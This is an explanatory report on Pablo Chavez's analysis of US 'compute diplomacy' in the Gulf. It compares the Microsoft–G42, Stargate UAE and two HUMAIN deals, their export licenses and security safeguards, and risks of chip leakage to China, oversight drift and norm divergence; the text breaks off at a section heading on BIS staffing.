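# Pablo Chavez on compute diplomacy and US AI partnerships with the Gulf

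## Who is Pablo Chavez, and which Gulf AI deals does he analyze?

Pablo Chavez is a technology policy researcher who studies the agreements under which US companies supply AI chips, cloud services and data centers to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. He supports these deals but thinks they will serve American interests only if Washington stops bargaining case by case and sets enforceable rules on who gets the technology and on what terms.

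The deals are examples of compute diplomacy, the use of access to compute to win influence over other countries. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialized chips in data centers, that trains and runs AI models. (Chavez calls the practice "compute-enabled diplomacy".) In his main text on the subject, the October 2025 issue brief *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) compares four deals and warns that without real oversight they could spread AI that is "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

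### Career and disclosure

Chavez holds outside fellowships at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the brief, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Before that, he spent most of his career in policy jobs at technology companies. His CNAS biography, *Pablo Chavez*, lists work as chief counsel to Senator John McCain, an early policy job at Google, and four years building LinkedIn's policy team from 2014. After Microsoft bought LinkedIn, he became Microsoft's General Manager for U.S. Public Policy. He then ran global policy and government relations for Google Cloud from 2018 to 2022.

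He still advises companies. CSET's *Pablo Chavez* mentions "leading corporations and nonprofit organizations", and neither biography names them.

Chavez once led US public policy at Microsoft, which is a party to the first of his four deals, the one that comes out best governed in his comparison. He had left the company about six years before it signed, and he calls the deal's safeguards "largely untested". His brief states that its views are solely his own. In a fuller disclosure in *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a June 2026 essay on his newsletter, Chavez (2026) writes that he holds advisory roles with several organizations but takes neither pay nor instructions from anyone for the views he expresses, apart from an occasional honorarium from a publisher or event organizer. The disclosure leaves open whether any party to the Gulf deals is a client.

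### Chips and export licenses

Training a large AI model requires an enormous number of simultaneous calculations, which ordinary processors are bad at. Developers need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for parallel computation, and the American company Nvidia sells most of the advanced ones. The Gulf deals center on Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip that Chavez prices at $51,000 to $56,000 each. Supply is tight enough that he worries that a chipmaker could put foreign governments' projects first and leave fewer chips for the US public sector.

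Until recently, governments bought such chips in small numbers, but the Gulf states now talk about hundreds of thousands. When Chavez (2024) surveyed national AI projects in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, France was upgrading a state supercomputer with 1,456 Nvidia chips and Denmark had just opened one with 1,528.

Gulf buyers need a US export license to get advanced chips. An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer, usually with conditions on who may use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licenses for advanced chips and enforces compliance. BIS may inspect chips after they arrive, but Chavez points out that these checks may be rare compared with the volume of exports because the bureau has limited resources.

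The policy behind the licenses has changed a good deal. In October 2023 the Biden administration widened chip controls that it had first aimed at China, so that sales to many other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, also needed a license. It did so partly because it worried that the UAE could become a conduit to China. Emirati officials accepted the security argument but were frustrated by how Washington applied it and by the category it put their country in, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think tank.

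In January 2025, days before leaving office, the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries faced limits, and adversaries could buy nothing. Even friendly governments objected, including Poland, a NATO member left out of the top tier. Chavez shares the rule's aim of managing the spread of risky capabilities but faults its rigid national categories. He reports that key partners could not tell whether the barrier they faced was political or technical.

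The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, the same week the president toured the Gulf. BIS stopped enforcing it but had not yet published the formal notice of rescission when Chavez wrote. In July 2025, the administration released the AI Action Plan and an executive order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, cloud, models and applications sold as a package. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack". Washington had moved from rationing chip exports to promoting them, and the Gulf deals were the first large test of the new policy.

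### The four deals

Chavez chose four initiatives from many, based on their structure, the prominence of the companies and a balance between the two countries. He used only public sources. This report gives data center capacity in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, the industry's usual measure of size. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Deal | Date | Money | Planned scale |
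| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–G42 (UAE) | April 2024 | $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud inside G42 data centers |
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | No official figure at launch; Chavez's upper estimate is $14.4 billion | 1 GW first phase, 5 GW campus |
| AWS–HUMAIN AI Zone (Saudi Arabia) | May 2025 | Over $5 billion, split undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| NVIDIA–HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | May 2025 | No official figure; Chavez's upper estimate is $6.4 billion | 18,000 chips first, 500 MW |

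G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, and the state effectively controls it. Its majority shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft's investment gave it a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Because G42 had past ties to Chinese firms such as Huawei, the two companies also signed a binding security contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA). CSIS reports that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than the Microsoft agreement provided.

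Chavez also analyzes a larger deal, Stargate UAE. The name strictly refers to the first gigawatt of a 5 GW campus, though Chavez sometimes uses it for the whole campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States and ties it to a new government-to-government framework, the Acceleration Partnership. G42 is funding and building the campus. Its partners in the first gigawatt are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and the first 200 MW was to go live in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

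Both Saudi deals are with HUMAIN, which the kingdom launched in May 2025. Its Public Investment Fund owns the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) agreed to build an "AI Zone" with HUMAIN, a cluster of advanced chips for training and running models. This is in addition to a $5.3 billion cloud region that AWS had already planned. Under the Nvidia deal, HUMAIN buys the chips and operates them itself in what the companies call AI factories. HUMAIN says it aims to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 GW of capacity. Chavez calls the chip projections ambitious and unconfirmed.

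A chip import quota underlies the UAE projects. According to press reports in May 2025, a preliminary agreement between the US and the UAE would let the UAE import up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for US companies building in the country, such as Microsoft and Oracle. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same total and the same 20 percent share for G42 but calls the quota "guaranteed". Chavez is more careful, writing "reportedly" and noting that the duration and final quantity were still uncertain.

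Chavez's two cost estimates include a full-sized building but only the first chips to go in it. For Stargate UAE, he multiplies 100,000 GB300s by their unit price, which gives $5.1 to $5.6 billion, and adds $8.8 billion for building 1 GW of data center at $8.80 per watt. But a rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so by his arithmetic 100,000 chips need only about 200 MW. A full gigawatt could support some 500,000 chips, which would raise the total to between $34 and $37 billion at the same prices. The mismatch is larger in the NVIDIA–HUMAIN estimate, which puts about $1 billion of chips in a $5.4 billion facility. Those 18,000 chips would use around 35 of the facility's 500 MW. Chavez acknowledges this in a note and infers that the Saudis designed the site for expansion.

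### Why he supports them

Chavez gives three reasons. The geopolitical one is that building on American technology keeps the Gulf from building on Chinese technology instead. Huawei already sells cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and G42 used Huawei's equipment until its partnership talks with Microsoft. Chavez concedes that chips or access to them could leak from the Gulf to China, but he thinks giving up the market would be worse.

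Chavez's economic reason is that the deals open markets for two large US exports, chips and cloud services, and bring Gulf money into American AI. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States, according to the political economy publication Phenomenal World (2026), and the UAE committed to invest in Stargate's American data centers.

The remaining reason, which is strategic and more speculative, is that the United States might shape emerging international rules for AI by building security requirements and norms of responsible use into the infrastructure. Chavez writes that the deals "potentially" create this opportunity, and he acknowledges that neither partner is a democracy. This reason depends most on the enforceable rules he wants, because the deals would do little to promote American norms if nobody could see how the partner uses the machines, while Nvidia earns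 its revenue whether or not anyone audits the data center.

Chavez argues that China's chips and cloud companies are improving fast and that the opportunity for such partnerships may not last. His evidence on chips is suggestive rather than strong. He cites a report that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at running models, but the H100 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, and running a model is easier than training one. In 2025, a Gulf government that wanted the best hardware could buy it only from the United States. His argument is stronger for buyers who would accept adequate systems that are cheaper and come with fewer conditions.

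### Hybrid sovereignty

Chavez says the Gulf states get "hybrid sovereignty" from deals in which US firms supply the chips and often run the cloud. The host country owns and funds the facilities, and can claim control on that basis, while US firms keep control of key parts such as chips, cloud or models. He contrasts this with full-stack sovereignty, where a nation has authority over everything from the data to the models.

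The idea goes back to his 2024 essay, in which he looked at governments from Singapore to Spain and found that nearly all of their "sovereign" AI rested on foreign technology. The UAE's own Falcon models, for instance, were trained on Amazon's cloud. He concluded that most countries were "managing dependencies" and had little prospect of eliminating them. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) counts nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries by early 2026, up from roughly 40 in 2024. He applies the hybrid label to India, where the government allocates compute and funds national models but still relies on American chips. He also examines what assurance partner countries buying the technology have that Washington will maintain their access to it.

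The term "hybrid" covers a wide range of Gulf deals. Microsoft operates the cloud and AI environment in its UAE deal. In the NVIDIA–HUMAIN factories, the Saudi company will own and operate the whole installation, and the American share is limited to the chips and software inside it. Both arrangements are hybrid, but that label alone indicates little about how much control Washington would have over either, so Chavez compares them deal by deal.

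### Licenses and construction since the brief

When the brief came out in October 2025, only the Microsoft deal had a publicly known chip license, issued in September 2024. Also in October 2025, Washington licensed exports for US firms' own operations in the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. Phenomenal World notes that HUMAIN's limit was nearly double the 18,000 chips in the original announcement. G42's was about a third of its reported yearly share. By Chavez's power figures, 35,000 chips need around 70 MW, so each approval covers a real but modest start. Neither buyer appears to have published how many of the chips it has received.

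Construction has lagged behind the announcements, and war has affected plans in the UAE. After US and Israeli airstrikes in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors, and in March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that the 5 GW campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground. The first gigawatt is going ahead at the original location with added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. The story puts the cost of that first phase at $30 billion, twice Chavez's upper estimate and not far below what his method gives for a gigawatt of capacity filled with chips.

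It is doubtful that any of Stargate UAE was running by the end of 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 MW as "expected to operate in 2026". A press release of 17 November, published by IT Business Net as *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026), described it as "supposed to be live this year". It seems that no launch had been announced by early December.

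Much of the construction in Saudi Arabia has barely begun. HUMAIN and a local developer, DataVolt, started work around the beginning of September on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, the trade publication MEED reported in *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In mid-October HUMAIN was still inviting bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The company says its plan for more than 6 GW is on schedule despite the war, and it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026). It has secured some financing through $667 million in deals with Infra, which Arab News reported in November in *Humain, Infra sign $667m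 financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced plans to expand its Nvidia partnership by up to 84 MW, of which 50 MW would serve an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the expansion would include about 6,000 Blackwell chips, with installation due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, and about 21,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 MW counts toward the 500 MW in the original plan. If it does, it would make up about a sixth of that total.

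The AWS–HUMAIN AI Zone is the hardest of the four to follow. Combs (2026) wrote in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that, at the end of August 2026, Amazon's cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch within the year. That project was most likely the separate $5.3 billion cloud region, which AWS had always planned to open in 2026.

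## Who controls the Gulf data centers, and on what security conditions?

In Chavez's comparison, US control is strongest in the Microsoft–G42 deal and weakest in the NVIDIA–HUMAIN one. He looks at who owns the building, who runs the cloud and the AI models on it, and what oversight US officials have. The table describes the deals as of October 2025, when he wrote and several terms were still under negotiation.

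| Deal | Building | Cloud | Models | US oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–G42 | G42 | Microsoft | Microsoft runs the AI environment, G42 its own applications | Export license and security contract (IGAA) |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | US firms (expected) | OpenAI and others (expected) | Acceleration Partnership; no license disclosed |
| AWS–HUMAIN | Undisclosed | AWS | HUMAIN builds and runs Saudi models | Ordinary export controls; no license disclosed |
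| NVIDIA–HUMAIN | HUMAIN (expected) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Ordinary export controls; no license disclosed |

The cloud column probably matters most. A cloud operator opens customer accounts, assigns chips to jobs and keeps the logs, so Microsoft is well placed to notice if an unfamiliar customer starts a large training run on its system in the UAE. No American company will be in that position at HUMAIN's AI factories. Chavez argues that risks become harder to identify as the United States gets farther from the systems where people train and run models, and as its role in daily operations becomes less direct.

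Control also depends on who owns the buildings. Data centers on Emirati soil fall under Emirati jurisdiction unless the US and the UAE agree otherwise, so Washington can rely only on contracts and license conditions. Chavez warns that a host country's sovereignty over the site may eventually override American influence, whatever the parties intended.

Chavez's comparison tends to treat control by an American company as control by the United States, but the two can differ. Microsoft may see much of what happens on its cloud, while BIS learns only what Microsoft reports or an inspection reveals. Chavez recognizes part of this problem when he complains that no US agency is responsible for monitoring how partners use American AI systems abroad.

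HUMAIN will still depend on American suppliers, which gives Washington control over future deliveries. But that control doesn't help US officials see what a buyer is doing with the chips it already has.

### The Microsoft–G42 contract

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement binds only Microsoft and G42. The US and UAE governments had a say in drafting it, and each company gives security assurances to its own government. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Microsoft, through the deal announcement and a May 2024 Reuters interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Free Malaysia Today ran the interview as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*.

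The companies' basic commitment is to follow US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, according to Microsoft (2024). G42 must also comply with US regulations as they change. This mattered in 2024 because the United States restricted exports of AI chips but not of AI models. It also means G42's obligations shrink if the United States relaxes its rules.

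G42 must also check its customers under a "know your customer" rule like the one banks use. Chavez says the rule is meant to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft executives described a narrower restriction to Reuters, saying that G42 will not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a Chinese firm could use a finished model on the same system.

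The isolation of chips and model weights is less settled. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them in effect has the model. Smith told Reuters that a later phase of the deal could send weights abroad, but he gave no date. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and he thought a technical solution was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for chips and weights, with its own entry restrictions. Microsoft had only considered this option, as Chavez also reports.

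Chavez also reports that a joint Microsoft–G42 committee is meant to meet every quarter to review compliance and risk. He cites Microsoft's April 2024 announcement, which doesn't mention a committee, though one may well exist.

If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft told Reuters that it would not have to go through the Emirati courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries. But enforcement depends on Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and sits on its board, so a heavy penalty would damage Microsoft's own investment.

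### Voluntary steps and gaps in coverage

G42 took other steps that Chavez says the contract did not require. It removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and promised to screen business partners against the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties. He regards these as decisions the company made under geopolitical pressure.

*Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, instead lists G42's break with Chinese firms among the Biden administration's security requirements. Both accounts could be right if officials insisted on the break but the contract left it out. In that case, Microsoft could hardly penalize G42 for working with Chinese firms again.

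G42's sale of its Chinese stakes may have changed less than it seems. The investments went to a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman and majority shareholder, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, which cites Bloomberg.

Neither Microsoft nor G42 has released the text of the IGAA, so outsiders cannot verify the duties it imposes. Chavez thinks it covers only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers. Other AI infrastructure that G42 builds through its subsidiaries Core42 and Khazna appears to be outside the agreement, as do some projects that use Microsoft's technology but that Microsoft does not run. His example is a government cloud for Abu Dhabi that Microsoft and Core42 announced in March 2025.

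If he is right, coverage depends on who operates the cloud and hardly at all on who owns the building. Khazna is now delivering another 200 MW of data center capacity as part of Microsoft's investment in the UAE, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion*. The IGAA would presumably apply to whatever Microsoft itself runs there.

### Objections in Congress and the first chip license

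The secrecy bothered members of Congress. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing despite the deal's importance for national security. He worried that the safeguards would not protect American technology from Chinese espionage. Axios reported that the House select committee on China had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. The committee sent the administration a letter about the partnership in July 2024.

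Microsoft answered that the agreement already had safeguards against Chinese use and that the company would welcome a new legal framework for transfers of AI technology. Smith expected the government to adopt export rules that applied to everyone, "not just to Microsoft and G42". Chavez reports that, in response to congressional oversight, Microsoft also began leasing certain sensitive AI products to G42 instead of transferring them as planned. Microsoft still owns the leased products, which should make them easier to withdraw later.

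Chavez dates the government's first approval of chips for the partnership to September 2024. That month comes from a single unnamed source in the Axios report he cites, which broke the news on 7 December.

Unlike the IGAA, the license has conditions that the government itself can enforce. Axios reported that Microsoft must keep out personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties. The ban covers people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone who works for an organization with headquarters there. Nobody may use the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries. As of October 2025, these are probably the firmest known restrictions in any of the four deals.

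### Preapproved data centers

The United States already had a more standardized tool, the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) authorization, which BIS created in 2024. A foreign operator applies once to join a list of trusted data centers. It can then receive approved AI hardware under consistent rules, without a new license for each purchase. In return, it agrees to report on how it uses the site and to accept US government audits and inspections.

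The program is voluntary, and no Gulf operator appeared to have joined it when Chavez wrote. He suggests that the parties may have preferred custom agreements for strategic projects, or that the requirements may have been too strict. He doesn't say which he believes, and they could be the same explanation, since a company that can negotiate its own agreement has little reason to accept strict standard terms.

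Chavez writes that the VEU program does not necessarily give US officials a clear view of how an operator runs its infrastructure, divides compute among users, or trains and deploys models. Even if the operator files every report and inspectors count all the hardware, officials may not know whose models are running on the chips.

### The three-layer remedy

Chavez proposes combining three kinds of safeguard:

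- A government-to-government agreement would set outer limits, such as where the partner may deploy the technology, how much compute it may have and which national security protections apply. Washington would start from a standard text and add provisions for each country.
- A regulatory baseline, for which he suggests the Data Center VEU, would apply the same inspections and reports everywhere. He would consider making it mandatory for very large sites and riskier partners.
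- A company contract like the IGAA would turn these limits into daily practice, for instance by specifying who has access to the system.

The mix of safeguards would vary with the deal. If an American company runs the site, its contract could provide most of them, but if the host country does, Chavez would rely more on the government agreement and the regulatory baseline.

NVIDIA–HUMAIN is the clearest case of the second kind. As of October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia had announced no framework like the Acceleration Partnership, HUMAIN was not on the VEU list, and Nvidia and HUMAIN had announced no security contract. No one had disclosed an export license either. HUMAIN still could not take delivery of the chips without meeting ordinary export law, but no public information showed what it would have to do once it had them.

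The missing contract would be the hardest layer to supply. Nvidia provides chips and software, but HUMAIN runs the site. Nvidia could make checks on customers a condition of the sale, but it would have trouble telling whether HUMAIN carried them out. The two government layers therefore matter more, yet the proposal is weak here too, because neither a treaty-style agreement nor the VEU would reliably show how HUMAIN was using the machines. Chavez partly addresses this. Where a country's legal system cannot support oversight, he would make access depend on direct contractual control and on monitoring of the systems while they run. HUMAIN would then have to accept an American presence inside a facility that Saudi officials describe as a sovereign asset.

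The other three deals were incomplete as well. Stargate UAE had a government agreement with few published details, and AWS–HUMAIN had an American cloud operator but no known security contract. Microsoft–G42 had a security contract, but license conditions took the place of a regulatory baseline. Chavez calls this last deal an early version of his model.

He also wants the whole system to work quickly so that partners don't turn to Chinese suppliers while they wait. He would therefore simplify the VEU's compliance requirements, but he doesn't specify which ones to cut. This is a problem because the inspections and reports that make the program burdensome are also its purpose.

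### The November 2025 approvals

To receive the first chips they would operate themselves, G42 and HUMAIN had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were still open.

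The department did not publish the requirements. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman dates the approvals to 19 November and asks the government to publish the requirements so that companies know what to expect on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. Soliman strongly supports the exports, so skeptics are not the only ones who want the requirements published.

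The approvals partly matched Chavez's remedy. G42 (2025) linked its approval to Stargate UAE, so the project, which had only a government framework in October, now also had licensed chips with security conditions. The Commerce Department also mentioned a new AI partnership agreement with Saudi Arabia, which at least in name supplied the government framework that HUMAIN's deals had lacked. But the conditions were secret and specific to two buyers, whereas Chavez had asked for a transparent standard that others could follow.

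### The July 2026 relaxation for the UAE

Eight months later, Washington dropped the license requirement for G42. BIS published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and it took effect on 10 July. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a license. So can G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

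Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned companies not on the list, still need a license. They can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. Approved buyers remain subject to the general export rules on prohibited uses and users. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. The UAE reaffirmed its May 2025 promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change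 also creates revenue opportunities for US technology companies.

Some analysts think Washington got too little for it. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, an essay for the law and policy site Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write that it is "not clear what the United States got in return". They find no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They add that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, and that limits on remote access from China lapse because they were part of the licenses.

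BIS did cite something in return, but it was mostly money that the UAE had already promised. On security, the complaint seems right, judging by the public record. Private safeguards may survive, since the July rule does not cancel the IGAA. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also predicts that the compliance systems some Emirati companies built for earlier licenses will shape what US officials expect of others. But such expectations are weaker than license conditions, and the IGAA appears to leave out the chips that G42 runs for itself.

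Chavez does not appear to have commented on the July rule. It has some features he asked for in 2025, including a public list, a procedure for joining it and a short deadline. The list resembles the VEU because BIS clears buyers in advance. But the rule clearly departs from his remedy on enforceable oversight, the question he cares about most. A VEU operator accepts inspections and reporting in exchange for easier access, and the July rule does not require either from approved chip buyers. It also clears the Emirati military, while Chavez suggested a promise of civilian use as a possible safeguard even for close allies.

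The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Leber and colleagues cite reports that Emirati officials promised majority ownership by American investors, which would give Washington more oversight of G42. American ownership would also differ from the forms of control in Chavez's comparison, where American influence comes through the cloud, the contract and the license.

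## How could chips reach China, or US oversight fade?

The security conditions exist because the United States could lose control of its AI technology in the Gulf. Chavez describes three ways this might happen. Leakage means that China gets chips, model weights or the use of a data center. Drift means that a data center grows in small steps beyond what US officials reviewed. Norm divergence means that the technology stays where it should, but the partner's rules for using AI move away from American expectations. Leakage usually involves someone breaking a rule, but drift and norm divergence can happen without that, which makes them harder to spot and punish.

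### Leakage to China

Chavez counts diverted chips, exposed model weights and unauthorized access through intermediaries as leakage. Each calls for a different defense.

Smugglers have to take servers out of a building or ship them to a false address, and an inspector who visits the site can count the servers that remain.

A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country, train a model and download the result. CSIS warns that compute can be diverted in this way even when the chips are physically secure. An inspector checking that every chip was in its rack would miss this, because the evidence would be in the cloud operator's customer records and usage logs.

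Stolen model weights are worse in one respect, because a copy works on any suitable computer and nobody can recall it. The CSIS authors toured a G42 data center in late 2024, and G42 and Microsoft representatives told them its security matched normal US commercial standards. The authors found no evidence to the contrary, but they were less sure that commercial security would stop state-sponsored hackers as AI improves. They had the same doubt about data centers in the United States.

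Chavez thinks safeguards can reduce leakage but probably can't eliminate it. He calls leakage a "structural exposure" that Washington must assume and manage wherever it sends the technology, so he doesn't treat the risk alone as a reason to refuse the Gulf deals. But accepting some leakage requires deciding how much is too much, and he offers no measure. He says only that Washington should deny access while it cannot mitigate "core risks".

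### The evidence on G42

Chavez believes G42's break with China shows that the company seriously intends to align with the United States. CSIS gathered some supporting testimony. A G42 representative said the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. G42 also said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and in the hardware makers Honor and xFusion. Most of this testimony comes from G42 and Microsoft, which have a partnership to defend. One G42 representative also admitted that much of the scrapped equipment had already lost a good deal of its value.

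CSIS gives several reasons for doubt besides the transfer of G42's Chinese stakes to a fund that its own chairman oversees:

- China has retaliated against other countries that removed its equipment but made no public complaint about G42, which could point to a quiet understanding.
- The state-owned telecom company e& works with both Microsoft and Huawei.
- As of 2021, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that develops Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE.

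Chavez adds in a note that other Emirati organizations reportedly pursue AI partnerships with Chinese firms, outside any US oversight agreement.

These are suspicions, and none of them shows that a restricted chip or any compute time went to China. China's silence could have many explanations. The e& connection is more concrete, but owning part of a building company doesn't give anyone access to servers that Microsoft runs.

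Chavez's evidence is also thin. He writes that reports "continue to flag" possible diversion to Chinese companies, but he cites only an April 2024 paper on G42 by Clemmensen, Redlich and Rumley for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank. The paper came out about two weeks before Microsoft announced its investment. Leber and colleagues warn that the July 2026 relaxation may help China use American chips through Middle Eastern data centers, but that is a forecast.

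There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of G42 or HUMAIN diverting advanced AI chips. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first known license for the Microsoft partnership dates from September 2024, so there has been little time for a case to emerge, and outsiders would have trouble detecting remote use of the chips.

### Drift

Chavez illustrates drift with a Gulf operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips for a national AI factory. Demand rises, so the operator adds a few thousand chips, then more power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each change is minor and appears to follow the rules. After several such changes, the site has far more compute than US officials considered when they approved it, yet nothing has made them review it as a whole.

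At his figure of 140 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, the real sites have this much room to grow:

| Site | First chips | Racks | Power they need | Planned power | Chips the site could hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 100,000 | 1,389 | 194 MW | 1,000 MW | About 514,000 |
| NVIDIA–HUMAIN | 18,000 | 250 | 35 MW | 500 MW | About 257,000 |

The figures in the last column are too high because they leave out cooling and other equipment. If these added a third to the power draw, Stargate's first gigawatt could still power nearly 400,000 chips.

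Chavez notices the spare capacity but doesn't connect it to drift. The connection is an inference from his numbers, and it makes his example more worrying. An operator that already has the power and floor space can multiply its compute by buying chips, without constructing a new building that outsiders might notice. But the companies announced the size of these sites, so US officials have little reason to be surprised if the sites fill up. The growth becomes drift only if the safeguards stay at the level that suited the first chips.

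When Chavez wrote, Gulf buyers needed a US export license for each addition of advanced American chips. He passes over this quickly in his example of a site outgrowing American approval, but he identifies a gap in reviewing the total. An official may sensibly approve 5,000 more chips for a buyer with a clean record, and do so many times, without anyone checking whether safeguards designed for 100,000 chips still work for 300,000.

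Chavez wants officials to reassess a site's cumulative growth and perhaps demand stronger safeguards as it expands. Agreements between governments could also cap the amount of compute, though he doesn't propose a cap. He concedes that the specific risks of scale remain uncertain. One fairly plain risk is that sending hundreds of thousands of chips abroad each year would add to the work of auditing them, even if every shipment has a license.

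The objection has been weaker in the UAE since July 2026, because G42 can now add chips without a license and BIS can no longer track G42's growth even piecemeal through applications. HUMAIN's known approval is limited to 35,000 GB300s. In Chavez's 2025 comparison, the Emirati deals had more oversight than the Saudi ones, but on this point the Saudi deals now have more.

### Norm divergence

A partner could keep every chip secure, stay within its approved size and still use AI in ways that Washington dislikes. Chavez regards this as a mixture of the other two risks, drift and leakage. It develops gradually, like drift, and eventually leaves AI systems beyond meaningful American influence, as leakage does.

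Chavez gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which plans to train national models for government, industry and universities in large facilities that HUMAIN runs itself. Once these facilities are operating, US officials will have a limited view of who trains the models and for what purpose. Saudi practices on data use, transparency and military applications could then become established rules that differ from what the United States expects, "even if no technology ever leaks".

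This is a projection from Saudi plans. Chavez doesn't describe anyone using a Saudi model in an objectionable way, and he doesn't spell out what the US expects. He comes closest when he contrasts a democracy that uses AI for health services with an autocracy that builds predictive surveillance systems, which he thinks should face different restrictions. That contrast doesn't settle many cases in between, such as a police force that uses a general-purpose language model to search its files.

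Chavez would make partners declare their intended uses in advance and would build ways to audit those uses into the systems. A declaration would at least give Washington a specific promise to check. Checking it in a facility like HUMAIN's would be difficult, since the operator would have to share records about its own government's work.

### Staffing at BIS and the embassies

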